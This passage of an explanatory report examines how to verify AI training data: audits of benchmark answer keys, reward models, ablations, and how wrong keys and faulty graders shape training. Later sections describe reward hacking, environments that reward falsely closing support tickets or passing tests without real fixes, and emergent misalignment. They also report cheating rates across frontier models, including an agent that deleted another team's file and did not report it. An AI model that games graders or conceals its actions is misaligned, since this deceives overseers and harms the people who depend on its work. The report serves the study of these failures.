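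A worker can pass an entrance test and then stop trying, so companies also mix items with known answers into the ordinary work without marking them. Twenty hidden items are enough to catch someone who is guessing, but not to rank good workers. If a worker gets 16 of the 20 right, their true accuracy could plausibly range from about 60% to over 90%. Estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 250 items.

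The test items must also have answers that nobody disputes, so they tend to be easy and to measure care more than skill. If Anna's question were used as a hidden test, a tax attorney would first have to write the answer, and raters who talk to each other could soon recognise the question.

Blind solving checks the task instead of the worker. Someone who hasn't seen the answer key works out the answer, and a reviewer looks into any mismatch. Hiding the key matters because people can easily convince themselves that an answer they have already seen is right. The method works best when a question has many plausible wrong answers. Suppose two solvers are each right 70% of the time and reach the same answer independently. On a yes-or-no question, that answer is right 84% of the time. If there are ten equally likely wrong answers, it is right 98% of the time.

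Models can reduce the work of finding wrong answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models handle statistics, tested them on 73 multiple-choice exam questions. Researchers then reviewed by hand any question on which at most one model's answer matched the key. They found two wrong keys, both in a high school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The other questions with low scores were hard, depended on an image or referred to other questions. This check would have missed a wrong key if more than one model had chosen the same wrong answer.

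Question writers can also do some of the checking. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), contributors wrote out a full solution that was hidden from the models and the other contributors during the evaluation. In several cases, contributors found a mistake in the question while writing the solution and corrected the answer.

### What expert audits find

In an audit, experts review finished tasks for faults. The best public examples are audits of tests for AI models rather than of training data, because labs keep their training tasks private. But tests and training tasks are made in similar ways, and labs buy training tasks more cheaply and in larger numbers, so training tasks probably have at least as many faults.

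SWE-bench Verified, the test of bug fixing, had already been through one expert review. Three engineers checked each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and a further team rechecked any fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138:

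| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular implementation, so they reject other correct solutions | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". The description doesn't include that name, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails immediately.

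The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI re-examined, though people sometimes quote it for the whole test. OpenAI picked problems that a good model kept failing, which is where faults are most likely to be. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the 500 in the test, and the true share is higher only if some of the 362 problems that nobody re-examined are also faulty.

OpenAI recommended switching to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too and had withdrawn the recommendation by July 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher checking their findings, and software engineers in groups of five then reviewed the flagged tasks separately. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks at 27.4%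 based on the agents' review and 34.1% based on the engineers'. The engineers more often objected that tests were lax enough to pass an incomplete fix. A LessWrong user quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had audited the full set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That estimate excludes lax tests, which may explain why it is lower.

Humanity's Last Exam shows how selecting for hard questions can increase the share with errors. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote its 2,500 questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the organisers accepted a question for review only if leading models failed it. They logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. A question with a wrong answer key nearly always passes, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000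 attempts had wrong keys, about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 27%, would have wrong keys.

Expert reviewers then had to catch the errors, but they did not have to verify a full solution if this would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, later examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers. For example, the answer key gave oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, but only five atoms of it have ever existed, and predictions suggest it would be a solid. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a forum post about the findings, also quotes the organisers' reply. In their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting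 expert was enough to count.

The largest audit of the exam comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) approved only 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The repaired and uncertain questions make up almost three-quarters of the exam, but not all of their answers were wrong. Some repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and many of the uncertain questions were too specialised for the reviewers to settle.

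The change in scores gives a better estimate of the share of questions that were corrected. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on text questions where the auditors had corrected the question or the answer, and from 33% to 43% on all text questions. A 38-point rise on the corrected questions and a 10-point rise overall imply that about a quarter of the text questions were corrected. The 38-point rise may be somewhat exaggerated, because the auditors used models' answers to help find errors and so would most easily have caught errors where the models were right.

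An audit of a random sample can also put an upper limit on the share of errors that remain. *VeRA* (2026) generates new mathematics problems from existing ones, and its experts found no errors in 209 of them. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is at most 1.4%, or 2.0% if variants of the same problem share their mistakes. At the 1.4% limit, a lab that bought 50,000 tasks and found no errors in 209 chosen at random could still have about 700 bad ones. But about a quarter of the problems that the method had deliberately made harder failed the first inspection.

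### Reward models as a test of labels

A lab can check comparison data, which has no answer key, by training a reward model on it and measuring how often the model picks the answer labeled better in new pairs. If the same raters label the new pairs, the test mostly measures how predictable those raters are. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* called such a test "perilous", because a model can learn to exploit the raters' quirks and still score well. The raters' errors also limit the score. If they are right 84% of the time, a perfect reward model would agree with them only 84% of the time.

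Researchers prefer pairs of answers that have been independently checked. To build the benchmark RM-Bench, researchers had a strong model write correct answers, then planted errors in copies of them, sometimes by changing a single word. People verified the results. JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

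NVIDIA's best reward models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. The same starting model reached at most 77.3% and 68.6% after training on three other public datasets. This is good evidence that the new data is better. To find out whether the specialists made it better, one can look at the parts of the dataset separately:

| Training data | Samples | What raters needed | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
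|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No special qualification | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science | 4,918 | A relevant degree | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | Software engineering experience | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General, science and code | 32,413 | Mixed | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Everything | 40,476 | Mixed | 78.5% | 68.9% |

The science specialists' data did about as well as general data nearly four times the size. Better labels might explain this, but the questions were also different, and a reward model may gain little from more than 5,000 samples. The general raters didn't label the science questions, so the experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

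A benchmark can understate the quality of labels when the raters were told to use different criteria. On the coding part of JudgeBench, the model trained only on code scored 54.8%, below the 59.5% of the model trained only on general questions. Wang and colleagues think this is because they had told the engineers who labelled the code to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while JudgeBench measures only correctness.

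The reward model that scored highest on RM-Bench was trained on the multilingual data, where raters agreed least. Kappa was 0.857 for that data and about 0.896 for the rest. The difference in scores seems to come from how the models handle answer length. When the right and wrong answers were equally short, the model trained on English data was 84.6% accurate and the multilingual one 84.7%. When the wrong answer was longer than the right one, their accuracy fell to 59.8% and 78.3% respectively. English raters may have agreed more partly because they all liked longer answers, though a different company recruited them and the questions came from different sources.

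Even an accurate reward model isn't guaranteed to train a good chatbot. NVIDIA trained Llama 3.3 70B separately with three reward models. Before this training, it scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The score rose to 69.8 with the multilingual reward model, 87.0 with the English one, and 80.7 with an older NVIDIA reward model that got only 70.7% on RM-Bench. Arena Hard is graded by a language model that may itself favour long answers, which would help the English reward model, so it's not clear which benchmark is more reliable.

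### Training with and without the data

Ablation is the most direct test because it measures the improvement the lab is paying for. The lab trains one copy of a model with the new data and another without it, or with a cheaper alternative, and keeps everything else the same. It then compares the two on tasks that neither has seen. Researchers can use this method to tell whether correcting a dataset such as BIRD, a collection of database questions, was worth the effort. The restaurant experiment compared raters this way and found that the expert's advantage depended on the task, which agreement figures could not have shown.

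No other measure accounts for what the model already knows. Even ten thousand correct labels don't improve a model that would have chosen all of them anyway. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that excluding workers with lower agreement rates did not help either.

The main drawback is the cost. Results vary from run to run, so a careful lab might train three copies of a model on each of two datasets. If each run cost as much as Mercor's on GLM 4.7, the six runs would cost $3 million in compute, and 1,800 tasks at $2,000 each would add $3.6 million. Small improvements are also hard to detect. If two equally good models each answer a different random set of 500 questions and get about half right, their scores can differ by six points by chance. Using the same questions for both reduces this variation, but not enough to make a one-point gain meaningful.

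The value of a dataset also depends on what else is in the mixture. NVIDIA's reward model scored 68.9% on JudgeBench when trained on all four parts of its dataset, and leaving out any one part raised the score to between 70.3% and 73.7%. Judged only by these results, every part would look harmful, though some of the gaps are small enough to be chance. Testing every combination of ten datasets would take 1,024 runs.

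Labs can save money by running ablations on small models, but the results may not hold for large ones, since a task that a small model always fails might be the right difficulty for a larger model. A low pass rate also doesn't distinguish a hard task from one with an incorrect answer key.

Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese business article about the boom in data companies, reports that model developers have begun to run ablations, calculate the return on the data they buy, and blacklist suppliers whose data is messy. A researcher told Huxiu about a team that had divided its model's work into more than twenty basic abilities and 80 to 90 areas of use. The team adds data for one of these at a time, adjusts the proportions, and checks which abilities have improved.

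This only works if the tests of those abilities are sound. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered, from the software's release notes, a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description did not. In an ablation scored on those tasks, a copy of the release notes might have looked like better training data than examples written by engineers.

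## What wrong answers and faulty graders do to a model

Suppose a lab turns Anna's question into a training task. The model has to name the month in which she stops qualifying, and a program compares its answer with an answer key. Anna moved out in August 2024, so the right answer is August 2027. But the task writer remembers only that the rule involves two years, adds two years to the date Anna moved out, and records August 2026 in the key. The model makes 16 attempts. Twelve arrive at August 2027, and four repeat the task writer's mistake.

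The program gives those four attempts a reward of 1 and the other twelve a reward of 0. GRPO's advantages are the same size as when two attempts in eight mentioned the deadline, because a quarter of the attempts again earn a reward. But now each wrong attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each right one about −0.58.

With the correct key, each right attempt would have received an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The faulty key reverses the direction of every update, and the rarer the mistake it rewards, the larger the advantage for each attempt that makes it. If only one of the 16 attempts had matched the faulty key, its advantage would have been +3.87.

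A typing error in the key, such as August 2072, would have done much less damage, because no attempt would match it, every advantage would be zero, and the lab would only have wasted the cost of 16 attempts. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label "active" if the model sometimes produces it and "inactive" if it never does. Mistakes that people are prone to make are probably often active, since models learn from what people write. A wrong demonstration can do damage even if the model would never have produced it, because training on a written answer makes that answer more likely.

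### Errors that only slow learning

A grader can also make mistakes when the answer key is right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. Programs that compare final answers mostly fail by rejecting correct ones, for example because the model wrote 0.5 and the key has 1/2. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right. Language models used as graders more often accept wrong answers.

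If the errors are random, a single number predicts their effect. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, one language model used as a grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Right answers received an average reward of 0.838 and wrong ones 0.336, a gap, called *J*, of about 0.50. A perfect grader has a *J* of 1. GRPO compares a model's attempts with one another, so only the gap matters, and the model being trained should learn roughly half as fast as it would with a perfect grader. A rule-based program that rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones has a *J* of about 0.90. If *J* is zero, the model has nothing to learn from, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse.

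Some models can learn despite a lot of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes *J* 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed 30%, although a *J* of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

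### Gains from worthless rewards

A reward decided by a coin flip has a *J* of zero, so it should teach a model nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried it anyway. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model had given most often in 64 attempts before training | 27.1 |
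| The model's most common answer, on problems where the key marked it wrong | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any final answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The rewards with no useful information rarely helped two other model families, Llama and OLMo, and sometimes made them worse. Labs could spend much less on answer keys if these gains were real and general, but the Llama and OLMo results suggest they are not general.

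Shao and colleagues found a likely reason in how the Qwen model solves problems. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, even though it had no way to run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it. Training raised the share with code above 90%, even when the rewards were worthless. In a revised version of their paper from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's limit on the size of each update. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to at most 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Random increases and decreases then no longer cancel out, and the model shifts towards what it already tended to do.

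Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that MATH-500 problems had leaked into Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the test, while a Llama model could do this for only 3.8%. On a new benchmark without this leak, only correct rewards consistently improved performance. The results from Shao and colleagues also support this explanation. On a 2025 competition that none of the models could have seen, the four other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct answers did clearly better.

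Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled, because another study found that the update limit had too little effect to matter and reported gains in other model families. But even Shao and colleagues now write that random rewards can produce gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The coin-flip result gives good reason to distrust experiments on one model and an old test, but it is weak support for buying cheaper answer keys.

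### How wrong the wrong labels were

The 24.1-point gain from incorrect answers is harder to dismiss, since those labels should have pushed the model in the wrong direction. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of these answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise a right answer written in a different form.

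The researchers then checked the whole set for supposedly wrong labels that were in fact correct, and removed them. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, a program compared the label with that list, and GPT-5 looked for matches the program had missed. The researchers read 100 of the final decisions and found no errors. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems, each paired with a wrong answer.

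Zhu and Kang trained the same Qwen model on this set, with 16 attempts per problem. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a copy trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. Shao and colleagues had found a gap of 5 points on MATH-500. The cleaning nearly doubled the apparent harm, although the two gaps come from separate training runs.

The model trained entirely on wrong answers still did better than the untrained model when each had one attempt, so Zhu and Kang's description of noisy data as "destructive" is a little strong for this result. The gain probably came from something other than the labels, because a reward for format alone worked as well or better. With several attempts, the model trained on wrong answers scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained one, because training had made it repeat answers it already tended to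 give. It received 149% more reward than the copy trained on correct answers, because the wrong labels came from its own mistakes. Its solutions to the hardest problems also shrank from 1,343 tokens to 932.

In a further test, the researchers replaced each key with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. Only attempts that matched the number were rewarded, whereas random rewards can go to any attempt. The model fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score. Most of these keys must have been inactive, which would waste computation but do little else. The drop may have come from the few lucky guesses that matched, because GRPO gives a rare success a very large advantage.

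The results for smaller shares of wrong answers are more useful, because no lab would knowingly buy a dataset with only wrong answers. With 10% wrong labels, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points, and the loss grew steadily to 9.8 points at 100%. The audits of public tests suggest that training tasks could easily have error rates between 10% and 100%. Even a loss of a few points matters, since all of the reinforcement learning in *DeepSeekMath* raised its model's accuracy by about five points.

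Zhu and Kang also tried five improved versions of GRPO on data with 50% wrong labels. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary GRPO trained on correct labels. One version corrects for label errors mathematically, and the researchers supplied the true error rate. But the correction assumes errors are random, and these errors depended on the question and matched the model's own mistakes.

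### Errors that people made

Most of these experiments use errors that researchers planted, but BIRD, the collection of database questions, contains errors that people made while trying to get the answers right. Each item pairs a question in English with a query in SQL, a language for retrieving data. During training, the grader runs the model's query and the recorded one, and gives a reward if the results match.

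Zhu and Kang drew 600 training items at random and found 372 faulty, with one researcher proposing corrections and another verifying them. They then trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters, once on the original items and once on the corrected ones. The models trained on the originals scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test. The mathematical correction for noise didn't help consistently here either.

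This is the best evidence in the dispute because the errors are real, the models are much larger than in most academic experiments, and the comparison changes only the quality of the data. The result is also encouraging for buyers, since a few careful people can review 600 items by hand. But 62% of the original items had errors, far more than a competent supplier should deliver, so correcting a better dataset would probably bring a smaller gain. The experiment shows that correct SQL is worth paying for, but it doesn't compare experts with crowdworkers, so it leaves open who can supply it most cheaply.

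### Letting the model repair the key

Yang and colleagues looked for a way to use faulty keys without human correction. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, on 800 mathematics problems and replaced between 10% and 90% of the keys with faulty ones. Inactive keys were strings the model was unlikely to write. For active keys, they used a wrong answer from the model's current attempts, so these keys changed as the model's mistakes changed during training.

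Their repair method relies on the fact that practice on problems with correct keys also helps with the others. In the early stages of training, the model's most common answer improves even on problems with wrong keys. The method works like this:

1. Train normally for the first few passes through the data, recording the most common answer to each problem.
2. Check whether a growing share of attempts gives that answer, and whether it has also been the most common answer over the course of training.
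3. If both are true, use it as the key from then on. Otherwise keep the original key.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The untrained model scored 24.8%.

| Share of wrong keys | Inactive | Inactive, with repair | Active | Active, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
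| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

When 90% of the keys were inactive, only 80 problems had correct keys, yet the model still gained more than 11 points. Inactive keys seem to act mostly like missing data. When 90% of the keys were active instead, the model ended up worse than it started.

Repair raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 points for inactive keys and 3.9 for active ones. The figures are noisy (repaired accuracy with active keys is lower at 30% than at 50%), so individual differences of a few points may be chance. In the run with 50% active keys, more than 90% of the answers the method selected were right. Repair succeeded where the modified versions of GRPO failed, perhaps because it changes the keys themselves and not just how the model learns from them.

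Another method ignored the keys and rewarded the model's most common answer. It scored 36.9%, slightly better than ordinary training with half the keys wrong. This small model therefore learned about as well without keys as it did with keys that were wrong half the time.

Repair works only if the right answer eventually becomes the most common one. If the model always adds two years to the date Anna moved out, the method will confirm August 2026, just as a crowd's vote would confirm a shared misconception. The method also works only with short answers that a program can count, so it can't fix a rubric for tax advice.

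### Why the studies disagree

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that models tolerate wrong labels much better than Zhu and Kang found. With up to 30% wrong labels, most models performed about as well as with clean ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse starting at 50%.

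Gupta and Joshi attribute such disagreements to the different kinds of error the studies plant. Random errors mostly delay learning, while wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes do lasting damage. This explains many of the conflicts, but not this one, because the tolerant models were also trained on their own most frequent wrong answers. Part of the disagreement may be about wording. After a gain of thirty points, a drop of two or three can reasonably be described as "close" to the clean result, or as a serious loss if the lab is paying for every point.

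The rest probably depends on the model, but the studies cover a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and few use a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Apart from BIRD, there is little public evidence on how wrong answer keys affect models close to the frontier.

### Flaws that a model can find

Some grading errors become more common during training because the model is rewarded for triggering them. Suppose a grader is right 99% of the time but accepts any answer with a certain unusual feature. A model that happens to produce the feature gets a reward, and training makes it more likely to do so again. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require.

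Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with arithmetic tasks in which a flaw in the grader caused accuracy to fall from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it, because honest attempts already succeeded more than half the time. In another experiment, a language model graded mathematics answers, and five of ten training runs collapsed after the model being trained found worthless outputs that the grader accepted.

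A faulty grader does not always harm the model. One set of programming tests was lax enough to pass some incorrect programs. Training on it raised the reward by an extra 8.4 points, while accuracy on better tests hardly changed. The inflated reward misled the researchers about how much the model had learned.

An error rate measured before training can be badly misleading, because the model's answers change during training and may shift towards ones the grader misjudges. Human raters misjudge answers too, for example by favouring those that please them. To know whether a grader is sound, a buyer has to test it on the model's own attempts as training proceeds.

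### Environments that punish good work

Tasks with simulated software can go wrong in more ways than an answer key. Auriel W, in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, draws on her experience of reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models. She describes three kinds of fault:

| Fault | What happens in training | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Stale cache | A simulated customer database returns old information, so a sales agent makes a sensible decision and fails | To avoid the correct procedure and send routine emails |
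| Reward hack | The grader checks only that a program's tests pass | To produce the expected results without fixing the bug |
| False resolution | A support agent earns a reward when a ticket's status changes to "resolved" | To close tickets while customers still have the problem |

The stale cache causes a good attempt to be marked as a failure, as the wrong key did with the twelve attempts at Anna's question. Random errors of this kind would mostly slow learning. But in Auriel W's example, the error occurs when the system is busy and the agent uses the database, so training discourages using the database. A software engineer could find this bug without knowing anything about sales. False resolution is a mistake about the work itself, and someone who has worked in customer support would be more likely to anticipate it.

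She also warns about information left over from one attempt that affects the next, and about simulated records that lack the typing errors and missing fields of real ones. She would rather have an environment stop with an error than continue with bad data, because the lab can then discard the attempt. If the environment causes more than 5% of attempts to fail, she says, the lab should fix the environment before worrying about the model. She bases this threshold on experience rather than an experiment. Complaints about quality are common, though. A researcher at a lab told Barber and Denain that many environments are useless because their makers used AI to copy websites and the copies are buggy.

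Mechanize attributes a familiar problem, code that passes its tests but works badly, to how labs obtained their early coding tasks. Many came from public software projects, where the programmers who made each change also wrote its tests. They wrote those tests to catch later changes that broke the feature, not to judge someone else's implementation of it.

According to Erdil, this causes two problems. Some tests can be passed only by including details missing from the task description, such as the internal name of a text box, so training rewards guessing those details. Other tests check too little, so training doesn't reward work beyond what they check. Erdil's example is a pop-up window with a text box. A test opens the window, enters some text and saves it. A real user might select the text by dragging the mouse and let go just outside the window, which closes the window and deletes the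 text. He says models often write code with this bug because hardly anyone writes a test for it.

Models also pick up habits from the limits set in training. They can work with only a fixed amount of text, but have no reason to save time. Erdil describes models that run a ten-minute command, keep only the last ten lines of its output, then rerun the whole command when they find they need more. Telling them to stop works for a few steps before the habit returns.

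Mechanize sells more carefully built environments and offers no experiment that isolates the cause. Models might also write fragile code because much of the code in their pretraining data was fragile. Still, Mechanize's explanation fits how GRPO works, and OpenAI's audits found both overly strict and overly lax tests in well-known benchmarks that had already been reviewed.

### When bad lessons spread

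Cheating on coding tests is more worrying if it spreads to other tasks. Erdil thinks the skill of guessing tests carries over poorly to other fields, since it depends on familiarity with particular tests. The tendency to cheat may carry over more easily. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

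Cheating can also pass from one model to another. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained six models on another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Of eight models trained without those solutions, two also learned to cheat, but their real performance only stopped improving. The samples are too small to show that the examples made cheating more common, but the examples may have made it worse when it happened. A lab that buys or generates demonstrations has reason to check the method behind each solution as well as the result.

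Training a model on bad answers to a narrow task can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers first saw this in GPT-4o after training it on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, repeated this and then tried ordinary advice. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of several fields, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. In every field tested, training on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned.

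The subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than the obvious ones. This matters for the argument about experts because a reviewer who doesn't know the subject can reject advice never to see a doctor but may miss a wrong answer full of plausible technical detail. However, these datasets contained only wrong answers, so the result doesn't show that a few honest mistakes in a tax dataset would make a model malicious.

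A possible explanation is that bad training data draws out a character that the model already learned in pretraining, one that would give such answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of four open models before and after training on misaligned data. Patterns related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, and patterns related to safety and to being an assistant became weaker. Artificially strengthening single patterns made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them the other way brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers traced the patterns to web pages with stories about villains and domination.

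Most of these experiments trained models to imitate written answers, but *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports broad misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model, after reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers. Deliberately rewarding errors is an extreme case. Zhu and Kang's database questions are closer to what a lab might buy by accident, but their study measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether thousands of subtly wrong answer keys in medicine or tax would also change a model's character.

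### How often models cheat now

The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
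| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. Open models from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest. "Cheating" covers more than fooling a grader. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

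A low rate on ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. CyberScoop adds that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that the researchers suspect training techniques are the cause.

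Companies that buy environments seem to share that suspicion. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of checking. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% suggests that developers can do a great deal to reduce cheating, but it doesn't show how those with the lowest rates did so. They may have bought sounder tasks, repaired faulty graders themselves, or trained their models not to cheat.

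## How the rater's competence changes a model's behaviour

Models in training learn to exploit flaws in automatic graders, and they can learn to exploit human raters too. Suppose raters compare two replies to Anna. One is short and warns her to complete the sale before the end of August 2027. The other is twice as long and tells her, in a confident tone, to take as much time as she likes. A tax attorney would pick the short reply, but a rater who has never heard of the residence rule can compare only how the replies look and sound.

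### From a rater's shortcut to a model's habit

If one rater in five knows the rule and picks the short, correct reply, while three-quarters of the others pick the long one, the wrong reply wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model trained on these choices will score the wrong reply about 0.41 points higher, since that gap gives a 60% chance of winning in the Bradley-Terry formula. Hiring ten times as many raters of the same kind would make the estimate of that gap more precise but wouldn't correct the error. A majority vote would also pick the wrong reply, but a reward model spreads the error further because it also scores answers that nobody has rated, and it may have learned that long, confident answers are better in general.

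Reinforcement learning then magnifies the gap. The penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point has a weight, β, and a smaller β lets the model move further. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* gives a formula for the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty. For two answers *a* and *b*, it implies

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(a)}{P_{\text{after}}(b)} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(a)}{P_{\text{before}}(b)} \times e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}$$

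If the model starts out equally likely to give Anna either reply and β is 0.1, it ends up giving the wrong one about 58 times as often as the right one. In practice, training usually stops before the ratio gets that high, but a 60–40 split among raters can still lead the model to give the majority's preferred reply nearly every time.

The same arithmetic suggests that a lab doesn't need every rater to be an expert. If slightly more than a third of the raters knew the rule, the right reply would win most comparisons, and training would favour it instead.

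### Summaries that copied the text

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI had hired raters choose the best of four summaries of a news article or Reddit post, then trained a model on their choices. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the human summaries.

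The researchers suspected that raters were mostly checking for copying, which is quick and easy. The raters had some reason to do this, since their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true. The researchers judged accurate 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the model trained on the raters' judgements, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries.

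The agreement rates also hint at a shared habit.

| Who labelled the same item | Choosing the happiest continuation of a story | Choosing the best Reddit summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two hired raters | 38% | 46% |
| A hired rater and a researcher | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

If the raters were just less careful than the researchers, a rater should agree with a researcher more often than with another rater. This happened with the stories. With the summaries, the raters agreed more with each other than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a habit that the researchers lacked. This is only weak evidence, because the figures involving researchers have a margin of error of about five points.

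A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reported much better results with raters hired through Upwork and two labelling companies. The researchers gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these judgements to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only on human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Close supervision may therefore provide some of the competence that labs now pay experts for. But the researchers also used larger models than in 2019, stopped collecting labels live during training and changed the algorithm, so the improvement can't be attributed to the raters alone.

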